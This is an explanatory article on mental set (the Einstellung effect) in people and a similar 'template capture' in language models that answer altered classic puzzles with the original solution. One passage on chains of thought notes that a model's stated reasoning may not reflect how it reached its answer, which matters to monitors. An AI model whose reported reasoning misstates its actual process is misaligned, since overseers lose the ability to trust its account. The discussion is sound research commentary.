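# Mental set and template capture in language model reasoning

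## Mental set in people and the matching pattern in language models

Mental set is a readiness to solve a problem by a method that worked before, which keeps the solver from seeing a simpler method or the correct one. Psychologists also call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or a setting. Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the classic demonstration in 1942, using arithmetic problems about jars of water. Later researchers found the effect in chess, engineering design, navigation and word puzzles. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look much like the ones mental set causes in people.

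The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle is a simple example. A farmer must take all three across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of them. Without the farmer present, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. A model's answer in *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) gives the usual sequence: take the goat over, return alone, take the wolf over, bring the goat back, take the cabbage over, return alone, take the goat over again. If the farmer only needs to take the goat across, one crossing is enough, because the wolf and the cabbage can safely be left together. Language models have nevertheless answered this version with the original seven crossings.

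A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a very large body of text, called the training data. The user then supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. Many models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought. Books and websites have reprinted the river puzzle many times with its solution, so its wording appears in the training data with the answer of seven crossings far more often than with the answer of one.

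An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle with a small edit that changes its correct answer. If the edit makes the answer obvious, as with the lone goat, it is a trivialised puzzle. "Template capture" is a working name for a model applying the stored solution of the familiar problem to the changed one, whatever the cause. Researchers have not settled on a term, and papers call it reasoning rigidity, recitation, phantom recall or reasoning delirium. Some of these names imply a cause. "Recitation" suggests that the model is repeating a memorised text, while "rigidity" suggests that it could change course and does not.

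### Luchins's water jars

Between 1925 and 1930, Karl Zener and Karl Duncker ran unpublished experiments in Berlin in which people who had grown used to one method overlooked an obvious alternative. In a McGill University thesis, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) traces Luchins's work back to these experiments. Luchins turned the idea into a standard procedure and used it to test thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling.

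Each problem gives the capacities of three jars, A, B and C, and an amount of water to measure out. The jars are unmarked, so the solver can only fill a jar to the brim, empty it, or pour from it into another. In the first practice problem with three jars, A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then fills A from it, leaving 106 units in B, and then fills C from B twice, leaving 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. Four more practice problems use the same formula with new numbers. For example, with jars of 14, 163 and 25 and a target of 99, the solution is 163 − 14 − 2 × 25 = 99.

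The solver then gets two critical problems, which can be solved with either the practised method or a shorter one. In one, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 and the target is 20. The practised formula works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but the solver could also fill A and pour off enough to fill C, since 23 − 3 = 20. In the other, the jars hold 15, 39 and 3 and the target is 18, so the solver could just add A and C, since 15 + 3 = 18.

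The practised formula fails on the next problem, called the extinction problem. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The formula gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, while the short method gives the correct amount, 28 − 3 = 25. Luchins placed two more critical problems after this one to see whether people would return to the formula after it had just failed. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese paper that repeated the experiment over many years, reprints the full list of problems.

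| Type of problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |

A control group skipped the practice and went straight to the later problems, and Luchins reported that virtually everyone in it used the short method. Shulman reports that among practised college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems followed the long formula. Many practised people gave up on the extinction problem and declared it impossible, according to *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, a Scientific American article by two psychologists who study the effect. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) infer that the difficulty must come from the practice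 and not from the problem, because people new to the task find the answer quickly.

Mental set has different effects on the two types of test problem. A person who uses the long formula on a critical problem gets the right answer but wastes a little effort. On the extinction problem, the same habit produces a wrong answer or none. The lone goat problem can resemble either type, depending on the question. If the question asks for instructions, the seven crossings resemble a long solution to a critical problem, because they do leave the goat on the far bank. If it asks how many crossings the farmer needs, "seven" is wrong in the same way that 42 is wrong.

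### How much practice it takes

Luchins believed that practice problems after the first would not strengthen the habit. He offered no systematic evidence for this, and for decades nobody tested it on the water jars. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. All the students were then given two critical problems, one extinction problem and two more critical problems. The researchers excluded 16 students who already knew of Luchins's jars and 10 whose sessions had gone wrong, which left 81 for the analysis.

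| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both critical problems before the extinction problem | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both critical problems after it | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

One practice problem cut the use of the short method from 76% to 22%. It took far more practice to stop people from solving the extinction problem, where only one method worked. Everyone in the groups with 5 and 10 practice problems solved it, but fewer than half of those with 40 did. Some students also switched to the short method after the extinction problem. In the group with 10 practice problems, the share using it on both critical problems rose from none to 60%. In the group with 40, only 29% used it on both afterwards.

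The trend is clearer than any single figure in the table, because the groups were small (between 9 and 21 people, judging from the percentages). The evidence for a decline is strong on the first critical problems (p < 0.001) but only just passes the usual threshold on the extinction problem (p = 0.048). Fatigue is another possible cause, since the people with 40 practice problems worked for up to half an hour longer than those with none. Crooks and McNeil doubt that it explains much, because solvers got faster with practice. The last practice problem took an average of 18 seconds in the longest condition and 32 in the shortest. They had also considered a rival prediction, that very long practice would make the method automatic and free people to notice alternatives, but they saw no such recovery within 40 problems.

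Even without practice, about a quarter of these students missed the short method at least once. The Japanese experiment suggests that this baseline varies. It tested successive classes in one science faculty on a revised set of jar problems, with 0, 2 or 4 practice items. In 1988, 69% of the unpractised students used the short method on both test problems, compared with 43% after two practice items and 22% after four. In 2003 the figures were 43%, 6% and 3%. Practice reduced use of the short method in both years, but the later students were less flexible even without it. People in an "unpractised" group still bring habits from outside the experiment.

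### Warnings, haste and real water

To break the habit, Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, just before the critical ones. More than half of them then used the simplest solution to the remaining problems, a much larger share than among people who had practiced without the warning. But many carried on as before, and some thought the phrase was just a few more words to remember. Crooks and McNeil suggest that such a prompt to reflect might help most after long practice, though their experiment did not include one.

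Haste, by contrast, made solvers more rigid. Luchins gave the problems to 98 schoolchildren as a speed test and told them that their teachers and principal would review the results. Only three solved the extinction problem, a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% for children under ordinary conditions. Shulman describes several experiments from 1950 in which frustration or threats to self-esteem also increased rigidity. In a separate experiment, the psychologist Milton Rokeach varied the time between seeing a problem and writing the solution, and the groups with the least time to reflect were the most rigid.

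In 1950, Abraham Luchins and Edith Luchins tested whether people would rely less on the formula if they used special jars and a supply of fluid instead of numbers on paper, since they could then see that a single pouring is enough. The results disappointed them. According to Shulman, they blamed attitudes towards arithmetic, and towards problem solving in general, which the participants carried over to the jars. In their 1950 paper, they also judged most of their earlier countermeasures ineffective. The danger is that "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual", according to the paper's abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces alongside a computer version of the task.

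These results can be read more charitably. Shulman pointed out that a practised person can apply the long formula to a critical problem in a few seconds. Looking for a shortcut might well take longer than the shortcut saves. Seventy years later, Binz and Schulz (2021) reanalysed Luchins's data and similarly explained the effect as a rational use of limited time. This explanation fits the critical problems well, because the habitual method takes almost no extra time there. It is harder to apply to people who called the extinction problem impossible, unless we assume that a run of successes gave them good reason to think further search would be a waste.

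### Recent practice and long experience

Luchins built the habit in a few minutes, in people who had never seen the task. Other sets come from years of experience. Huang, Tang and Hu (2018), in *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, call these the short-term and the long-term mental set. They argue that a long-term set needs a problem that resembles the ones a person knows, because the resemblance brings the old knowledge to mind, but that a short-term set may persist without it.

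Their experiments used Chinese characters. Participants had to remove part of a character so that what remained was another real character. The familiar method is to remove a radical, a component with its own meaning or sound, but some problems can also be solved by removing a single stroke. Participants first used the familiar method to solve either one practice problem or five to eight, and then tried a test problem. When the test character allowed both methods, the longer run of practice made the 32 participants slower and less accurate at the stroke solution. In a second experiment with 28 people, the test character had no radical to remove, so it looked unlike the practice problems and gave no cue for the familiar method. The habit still carried over, though in a weaker form. People were slower after the longer run of practice, but their accuracy did not differ.

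Anagrams show the other kind of set, since every literate adult has spent years learning to see words as wholes. Earlier studies had found that people are slower to get HEART from EARTH than from the meaningless THREA. Ellis and Reingold gave 60 students a string of three letters and three loose letters, and asked for a five-letter word that used the whole string and two of the loose letters. Correct answers took 15.3 seconds on average when the string was a word and 13.4 seconds when the same three letters were scrambled, with about the same accuracy. Familiarity with the word slowed the students down even though they had not practised anything in the session.

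A language model that receives an altered puzzle at the start of a conversation is closer to the readers of anagrams than to Luchins's students. It has solved no practice problems in that session, so whatever leads it to the old solution comes from training. The nearest human parallel is an expert, such as a chess master who overlooks a short checkmate because a famous longer one is on the board. A prompt with several solved examples before the test would be closer to Luchins's water jar experiment.

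If template capture resembles a long-term set, it should depend on the puzzle looking familiar. A re-dressed control, which keeps the altered puzzle's logic but changes its setting and vocabulary, should therefore not trigger it. For example, the farmer could become a courier who has to carry one parcel up in a small lift while two others stay in the lobby.

Success with the re-dressed version would strengthen the resemblance between people and models, but it would not show that the same process is at work in both. Very different creatures show this kind of behaviour. Shulman let ten rats learn a short path to food, used a harness to force each one along a zig-zag path some fifty times, and then let them choose. Over the next ten runs, they took the zig-zag path far more often than they had before the forced runs. Yet several species of monkeys and apes seem relatively unaffected when tested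 on a computer task modelled on the water jars.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

If a model answers the lone-goat puzzle with seven crossings, at least four things could have gone wrong, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

The simplest explanation for a failure is that the solver cannot do the problem. Luchins could rule this out for people because his control group solved the same problems easily. The re-dressed control serves a similar purpose for models. If a model fails with both the courier and the goat, it has trouble with the logic, and the famous puzzle isn't needed to explain the failure. If it fails with the goat but succeeds with the courier, it can do the problem, and the familiar wording is the likely source of the trouble.

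Alternatively, the solver may have missed the edit because the opening words called up the old puzzle and the changed clause never got enough attention. Some human evidence supports this. Chess experts who say they are searching for a shorter mate keep looking at the squares involved in the familiar one. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reviews research in which people thinking aloud as they look for another solution to the water-jar problem keep starting with the wrong jar. The elements of the old solution stay active even when someone is trying to find a different one.

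A third explanation is that the solver noticed the edit, took it for a mistake and corrected it. People often misremember puzzles when they pass them on, so someone who knows the river puzzle well might reasonably suppose that a questioner who mentions only the goat has left out the rest, and might answer the question that person probably meant to ask. Luchins's water jar task cannot test this explanation because, unlike an altered puzzle, a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 has no famous version for the solver to restore. The explanation is more plausible when a prompt merely omits the wolf and the cabbage than when it states outright that they are to stay behind.

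Finally, the solver may have seen and understood the change but followed the old method anyway, as people sometimes do. In *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022) tested whether people overlook a shortcut or see it and don't use it. In their task, a version of the water jars without words or numbers, 67 students learned to click on two squares in the right order and then on a triangle. In half of the next 48 trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and clicking on it immediately counted as correct. Only 7 of the 67 students took this shortcut more than half the time.

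Eye tracking showed that the students looked at the triangle's position more often when the triangle was there, so many of them had probably seen it. In a questionnaire, 29 of the 60 who mostly kept to the long method reported noticing that the triangle sometimes appeared early. The researchers then showed 34 students a video of the shortcut in use. Most adopted it, but 10 (29%) went on clicking the squares. Failure to see the shortcut does not plausibly explain why these 10 kept to the long method.

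The experiment is limited as evidence about altered puzzles. The long method still earned full marks, as on a critical problem, so the students had no need to give it up. A person could also look at a triangle without realising that clicking it would end the trial. But the experiment does show that people can look at an alternative, or even watch someone use it, without adopting it.

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn recount that when Luchins revealed the short method, some participants replied, "You did not teach us that method." They had taken the practice problems as an instruction and used the formula because they thought the experimenter wanted it. Developers also train a model to give the answers that people expect, so it may plausibly treat a familiar puzzle as a request for the familiar solution. This explanation overlaps with the third, and a single answer could involve both.

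The chain of thought offers some help in telling these cases apart. If it leaves out the fact that only the goat has to cross, the model may have missed the edit. If it includes a remark that the question must have left something out, that suggests repair. If it restates the new task correctly and then lists seven crossings, the fourth explanation looks better. These differences matter to a monitor, meaning a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or answer to judge whether it can be trusted. But a chain of thought may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, and the human evidence gives a reason for care. Scientific American reports that the chess players in the eye-tracking study sincerely believed they were searching the board for a better solution, while their gaze stayed on the one they already had.

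## Chess experts who miss the shorter mate

The players in that eye-tracking study were strong tournament competitors who had formed a set over years of play, so the researchers gave them no practice problems. Chess also lets psychologists measure how much a set impairs performance, because competitive players have an Elo rating based on their results against other rated players. The average is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200, so a Candidate Master rated about 2100 is three standard deviations above average.

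In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 players four problems that they could solve with the same well-known checkmate, then a fifth that also allowed shorter mates. Ten of the 12 missed them. But Saariluoma had no control problem, so the players may not have known the shorter patterns. He had also asked them to find a mate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further. In *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet redesigned the test to fix both flaws.

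### Two positions that differ by one bishop

In the two-solution position, White can win in five moves with a smothered mate, a pattern that young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen next to the black king, and the black rook that captures it blocks the king's last escape square. A knight then gives mate. But White can also win in three moves by bringing the queen to the edge of the board near the king and then capturing next to the king. Both solutions begin with the same queen check.

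The control position is identical except that one black bishop stands on a different square, where it guards the square the knight needs. The smothered mate therefore no longer works, but the three-move mate still does. The two positions correspond to Luchins's critical and extinction problems.

The researchers asked 34 experts to find the shortest win in the two-solution position while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Experts who missed it then tried the control. Twenty-four weaker players tried only the control.

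| Playing strength | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate, two-solution position | Found the short mate, control position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

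Every expert who missed the short mate in the first position found it in the control, so they all had the knowledge to find it. Having already studied an almost identical board apparently slowed them down rather than helped them, even though the smothered mate was no longer possible in the control. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later comparison in which experts of similar strength who saw only the control solved it in 37 seconds, while those who had first failed on the two-solution position took 78.

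### What the familiar mate cost

When a smothered mate was also available, International Masters did about as well at finding the shorter mate as Class A players did without that distraction. Masters matched Class B players, and Candidate Masters matched Class C. Each gap is three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, and a player rated 600 points below an opponent has almost no chance of winning.

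The groups were small, with 6 to 11 players each, and the comparison for the weakest players is weak evidence because two scores of 0% could hide a real difference. Firmer support comes from a second experiment, in which Bilalić and colleagues asked 36 other experts for the best move in a set of more ordinary positions. On the four harder ones, grandmasters and International Masters, grouped together, found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. The three weaker classes scored 91%, 66% and 47% on the matching controls, so the drop was again about three standard deviations.

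The strongest players escape the effect on some problems but not others. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, although they too noticed the smothered mate first. This result may overstate how well grandmasters do in general, since the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that an average grandmaster had a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate. In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one line of play saw three similar positions in a row. A standard pawn advance was right in the first and wrong in the second, where a bishop stood on a different square. In the third, the bishop stayed on its new square, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance right again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but the fifth and all seven of the other players did not. Most of the players mentioned the advance as a possibility, but many wrongly dismissed it.

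In the first experiment, all the experts kept looking after they had spotted the smothered mate, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. Those who found the shorter mate took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, and those who missed it searched for 8 or 9 seconds before giving up. Other experts underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other experts, who predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters found it.

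### Where the players looked

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008, *Why good thoughts block better ones*) recorded players' eye movements to find out what went wrong during those few seconds. One group of Candidate Masters saw the two-solution position and another saw the control. As before, nobody in the first group found the short mate and everyone in the second did.

The researchers picked out three squares that mattered only to the smothered mate and four that mattered only to the short one, then measured how long players looked at each set as the attempt went on. All the players with the two-solution position said they had looked for a shorter win after finding the smothered mate, but they kept looking at the smothered mate's squares throughout and spent little time on the others. Players with the control position at first looked equally at both sets, then turned to the short mate's squares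 just before they announced it.

In their *Scientific American* article *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) recall the players' shock on hearing that the quick mate had been available on the first board too. "No, it is impossible," one replied, insisting that it must have been a different problem.

Bilalić and colleagues propose that familiar features of a position activate a schema, a stored body of knowledge about what to look for and what to do. In their account, the schema directs the player's attention to the pieces and squares it involves. What the player notices there makes the first idea look right. Features that might suggest another idea get little attention, even though the player feels they are searching with an open mind.

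The same process usually helps. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an earlier experiment in which Charness and colleagues compared experts with intermediate players. Within their first five fixations (the pauses between eye movements), the experts looked more often at the pieces that mattered for the best move. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that this steering of attention also underlies many other biases, such as seeking evidence for what one already believes. The chess experiments did not test that claim.

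The eye-tracking evidence is limited because only five players attempted the two-solution position and gaze is an imperfect measure of what a player takes in. *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) found that experts take in a far larger area around the point they are looking at than weaker players do, provided the pieces form a realistic position. In the two-solution position, several squares of the short mate are next to squares of the smothered mate, so a player could have seen them without looking directly at them. People also tend to look at what they are thinking about, so the recordings are good evidence that the search stayed with the first idea, but they cannot show that the direction of gaze caused the failure.

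### When the familiar move is a blunder

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, avoided the problem of neighbouring squares by placing the familiar move and the best move in different parts of the board. They tested 17 experts and 17 novices, who were active club players without a rating. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions. Four were test positions, where a well-known mate seemed possible in one corner but a defending piece prevented it. These positions resemble altered puzzles because a small change has spoiled a stock solution.

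In one test position, the familiar move was still good for White, though not the best. Eight experts and eight novices chose it. Their gaze stayed on the corner throughout the attempt, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In interviews afterwards, two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices said they had not ruled out the mate. The others knew it was not there, or at least did not count on it, and thought the move would improve White's position anyway.

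In the remaining three test positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players who work through a blunder see that it fails and so have a reason to keep searching, while a good second-best move gives them no such reason.

This limit on the effect matters when comparing human experts with language models, because the old answer to an altered puzzle is often plainly wrong. A model that answers "seven crossings" when there is only a goat to take across may be failing where human experts usually recover.

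But the evidence for the limit is thin. It rests on one position of the first kind and three of the second, and every player saw the first kind before the others. One result from Bilalić and colleagues is also evidence against the limit. In their second experiment, players scored lowest on the position in which the familiar move loses by force. Even the top group missed the best move a quarter of the time, and only 13% of Candidate Masters found it. The loss may have been harder to see there, in which case a bad familiar move helps only when the solver notices that it is bad.

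Sheridan and Reingold also found evidence that experts can spend a long time looking at the old solution without being stuck on it. The experts who found the best move glanced often and briefly at the corner involved in that solution, and some later said they had been working out how their move would affect the pieces there. A measure of total looking time would count these glances as fixation on the familiar move.

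### Does expertise make people rigid?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether expertise makes people rigid. One view is that practice turns methods into routines that are fast but hard to interrupt. Bilalić and colleagues review several studies that seem to support this view. When Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge, for example, deep changes disrupted experts more than novices, though the experts still played better. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, gave people word-association puzzles whose baseball terms suggested a wrong answer. People who knew more about baseball did worse on these puzzles.

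Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies test people outside their field of expertise. Knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles, and bridge with new rules is partly a new game. They argue that within chess, more expertise brings more flexibility. Stronger players were more likely to see the best move at once, and more likely to find it later if they had seen the familiar one first. The researchers attribute both advantages to knowledge. A stronger player has met the rarer pattern more often and remembers it in more detail, so it comes to mind within the few seconds players spend on a second look.

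Their own measurements complicate this conclusion. Stronger players found more of the best moves, but the familiar solution reduced the effective skill of International Masters, Masters and Candidate Masters by about the same amount. International Masters may do well simply because they start with more skill. Sheridan and Reingold also found that equal numbers of experts and novices chose the tempting second-best move, which suggests that expertise is no simple protection. Expertise seems to raise the difficulty at which people get stuck, but it is less clear that it weakens the pull of a familiar idea. Even the Candidate Masters all found the best move in the easiest position of the second experiment.

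Evidence from other fields is mixed too. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* analysed 230 solutions from a science contest platform. People whose expertise lay further from the problem's field produced more creative solutions, but the paper tied this advantage to a focused style of search. Dane (2010) argues in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* that rigidity also depends on an expert's working environment and focus of attention, so experts can avoid it.

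### Requirements for a comparison with models

The chess studies used a control position to establish that the players were able to find the shorter mate. A comparison with language models would also need to establish that the model is able to solve the problem, which can be done with a control that keeps the problem's structure but changes its surface details.

The familiar smothered mate kept the experts from finding a shorter mate that they were able to find. Moving one bishop removed the smothered mate and changed nothing else on the board, so the experimenters could be fairly sure what had caused the failure. Rewording a puzzle changes far more at once, so a model's success on the new version would be weaker evidence of which part of the old wording had misled it.

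The third feature is a sincere but wrong report of having searched. The players did keep looking for several seconds after they found the smothered mate, so their reports were partly true. But they were wrong about where they had looked, and it took a camera to reveal this. A model may also write that it has considered other solutions, and checking that claim would require evidence beyond the model's own account. It is unclear whether "sincere" means anything when applied to a model.

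## Classic puzzles made trivial

In the chess experiments, moving one bishop was enough to show that the experts could find the shorter mate. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with 97 logic puzzles and brainteasers that appear on many websites. They made each one trivial by changing as few words as possible and called the result an "unpuzzle". Ten language models attempted both versions. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also made a control version with a different surface story.

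One of the original puzzles has 100 closed lockers and 100 people. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if closed, closing it if open), and so on. Each locker therefore changes once for every divisor of its number. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten lockers with square numbers end up open. In the trivial version, only the first two people take a turn, which leaves 50 lockers open. Google's Gemini answered 10 both times.

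### The chameleon puzzle

In another original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

P, Y and M stand for the three counts. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, P and Y each fall by 1 and M rises by 2. P − Y stays the same, while M − P and M − Y each grow by 3. The other two kinds of meeting work in the same way, so any meeting either leaves the difference between two counts unchanged or changes it by 3. The remainder when that difference is divided by 3 therefore never changes. Mathematicians call such a quantity an invariant.

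If all the chameleons are the same colour, the counts of the other two colours are both zero, and so is the difference between them. Two of the starting counts would therefore have to differ by a multiple of 3. But 13, 15 and 17 differ by 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

The trivial version changes 13 to 15, so there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons. If each purple chameleon meets a different yellow one, all 30 turn maroon, like the other 17. The answer is yes, and finding it doesn't require remainders.

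OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used remainders anyway. It calculated the remainder of P + 2Y when divided by 3, which is the same invariant as P − Y, and got 0 for the starting position. The remainder would be 2 if all 47 chameleons were purple, 1 if they were yellow, and 0 if they were maroon, so o1 concluded that they could all turn maroon. That is correct, but the argument shows only that the invariant does not rule maroon out. Because o1 never mentioned that the two equal groups can pair off, Malek and colleagues count its response as a correct answer with an incorrect solution.

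Gemini 1.5 Pro used the same approach but calculated the remainder of 47 divided by 3 as 1 instead of 2, and so ruled out the only possible ending. It answered no, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

Both models put the new numbers into their calculations, so they were not simply repeating a memorised text. But they kept the old method, much as Luchins's students kept using B − A − 2C. As a result, o1 did some extra work and left a gap in its proof, while Gemini could make a mistake that would not have been possible with the short method.

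### How often the original shows through

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Four people also read the answers of eight of the models, looking for assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original, which the researchers call "context corruption". The researchers used "delirium" only for wrong answers that matched the original's solution almost exactly.

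| Model | Original correct | Trivial version correct | Answers with carried-over material (of 97) | "Delirium" (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 56 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 59 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 | 14 |
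| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not counted | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 | 20 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted | not counted |

The gap runs from 13.4 points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's text gives a range of 9.1 to 54, which doesn't match its results. The researchers left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of the last two counts because these models often gave only a final answer.

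The original puzzle might explain most of the wrong answers on the trivial versions. Material from the original appeared in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers, 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36, and 37 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50. The rest, up to about a quarter of a model's wrong answers, contained no such material.

The gap probably overstates how much a random small change to a famous puzzle would lower scores, because the puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models still failed each edited puzzle, and to try a different edit if they didn't. This selection would also make any model the writers used for checking look worse than it should, and their worked example mentions Gemini.

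Some of the answers suggest what went wrong. In one puzzle, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is bank teller, since two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The trivial version adds that Linda is active in the movement, and the question becomes whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 identified the "Linda problem", set out the classic pair of options, explained the fallacy and chose bank teller. Its answer never mentions the added sentence, so o1 seems to have missed the change.

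In a classic riddle about ducks, one bird has two others ahead of it, another has two behind it, and a third is in the middle, which makes three ducks. An altered version has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five. o1 still answered three, explaining that "the chicken" was one of the ducks, nicknamed Chicken. This explanation clearly took the changed word into account, but it seems to have reinterpreted the word to fit the original answer.

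### The same logic in new clothes

The researchers made the re-dressed control by having o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrite trivial puzzles whose answers were numbers or categories. For example, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever supporters of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third club.

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Re-dressed trivial version |
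|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher on the re-dressed version than on the trivial one. Malek and colleagues take this as further evidence that models memorised the originals. They conclude that language models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning".

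The control supports the first of these claims better than the second. GPT-4o solved a third of the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording and half of them without it. It could evidently solve some problems that it had failed before, just as the Masters could find the short checkmate once the smothered mate was no longer possible. If the model can only mimic, the extra correct answers need explaining. Perhaps the version about football fans leads it to recall a stored solution to a simpler kind of problem. But if mimicry includes choosing a suitable method for an unfamiliar story and carrying it out correctly, it is unclear how it differs from reasoning.

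The familiar wording could account for all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's loss, but not all of o1's. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 14 points when the puzzles became trivial and gained 17 when the trivial puzzles were given a new story. o1 lost 27 points and gained back only 9. It still failed two in five of the puzzles with new stories, all of which should be obvious. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, but others may be template capture again, because the chameleon puzzle's structure of three groups that convert each other in pairs is still recognisable when the story is about football shirts.

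The way the researchers selected the two sets also introduced a bias. They kept a trivial puzzle if models failed it, and kept a re-dressed one only if the model that had rewritten it could also solve it. Because models answer inconsistently from one attempt to the next, these filters would lower scores on the trivial set and raise them on the re-dressed set even if the wording made no difference. At least seven of the nine models had no role in the second filter and still improved, which is some reassurance, though problems that are easy for one model are often easy for others. o3's gain of 5 points amounts to about three problems. o3 also showed no overall loss on these 64 puzzles, since it did slightly better on the trivial versions than on the originals.

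### Long solutions and wrong ones

In the original version of a river puzzle from the unpuzzle collection, four people who weigh 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg must cross with 20 kg of supplies in a boat that carries 100 kg. The trivial version raises the limit to 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg in total, so one crossing is enough. The original's plan of several crossings would still work, but it would be the wrong answer.

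Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that the group couldn't all cross at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and gave a plan with five crossings. The plan puts two people with a combined weight of 170 kg in the boat, which the old limit would have forbidden, so the model had used the new limit but kept the old routine of ferrying people back and forth. The plan works, as the long formula does on a critical problem, but the task was to find the fewest crossings, so five is wrong.

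*Misguided Attention*, by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), collects dozens of altered puzzles and explicitly compares models' errors on them to the Einstellung effect. One prompt is the lone goat puzzle, and every model tested on it gave the complicated solution to the original. A simpler prompt has only a man, his sheep and a boat that holds both. Most models still proposed several trips, and some took precautions to keep the man from eating the sheep.

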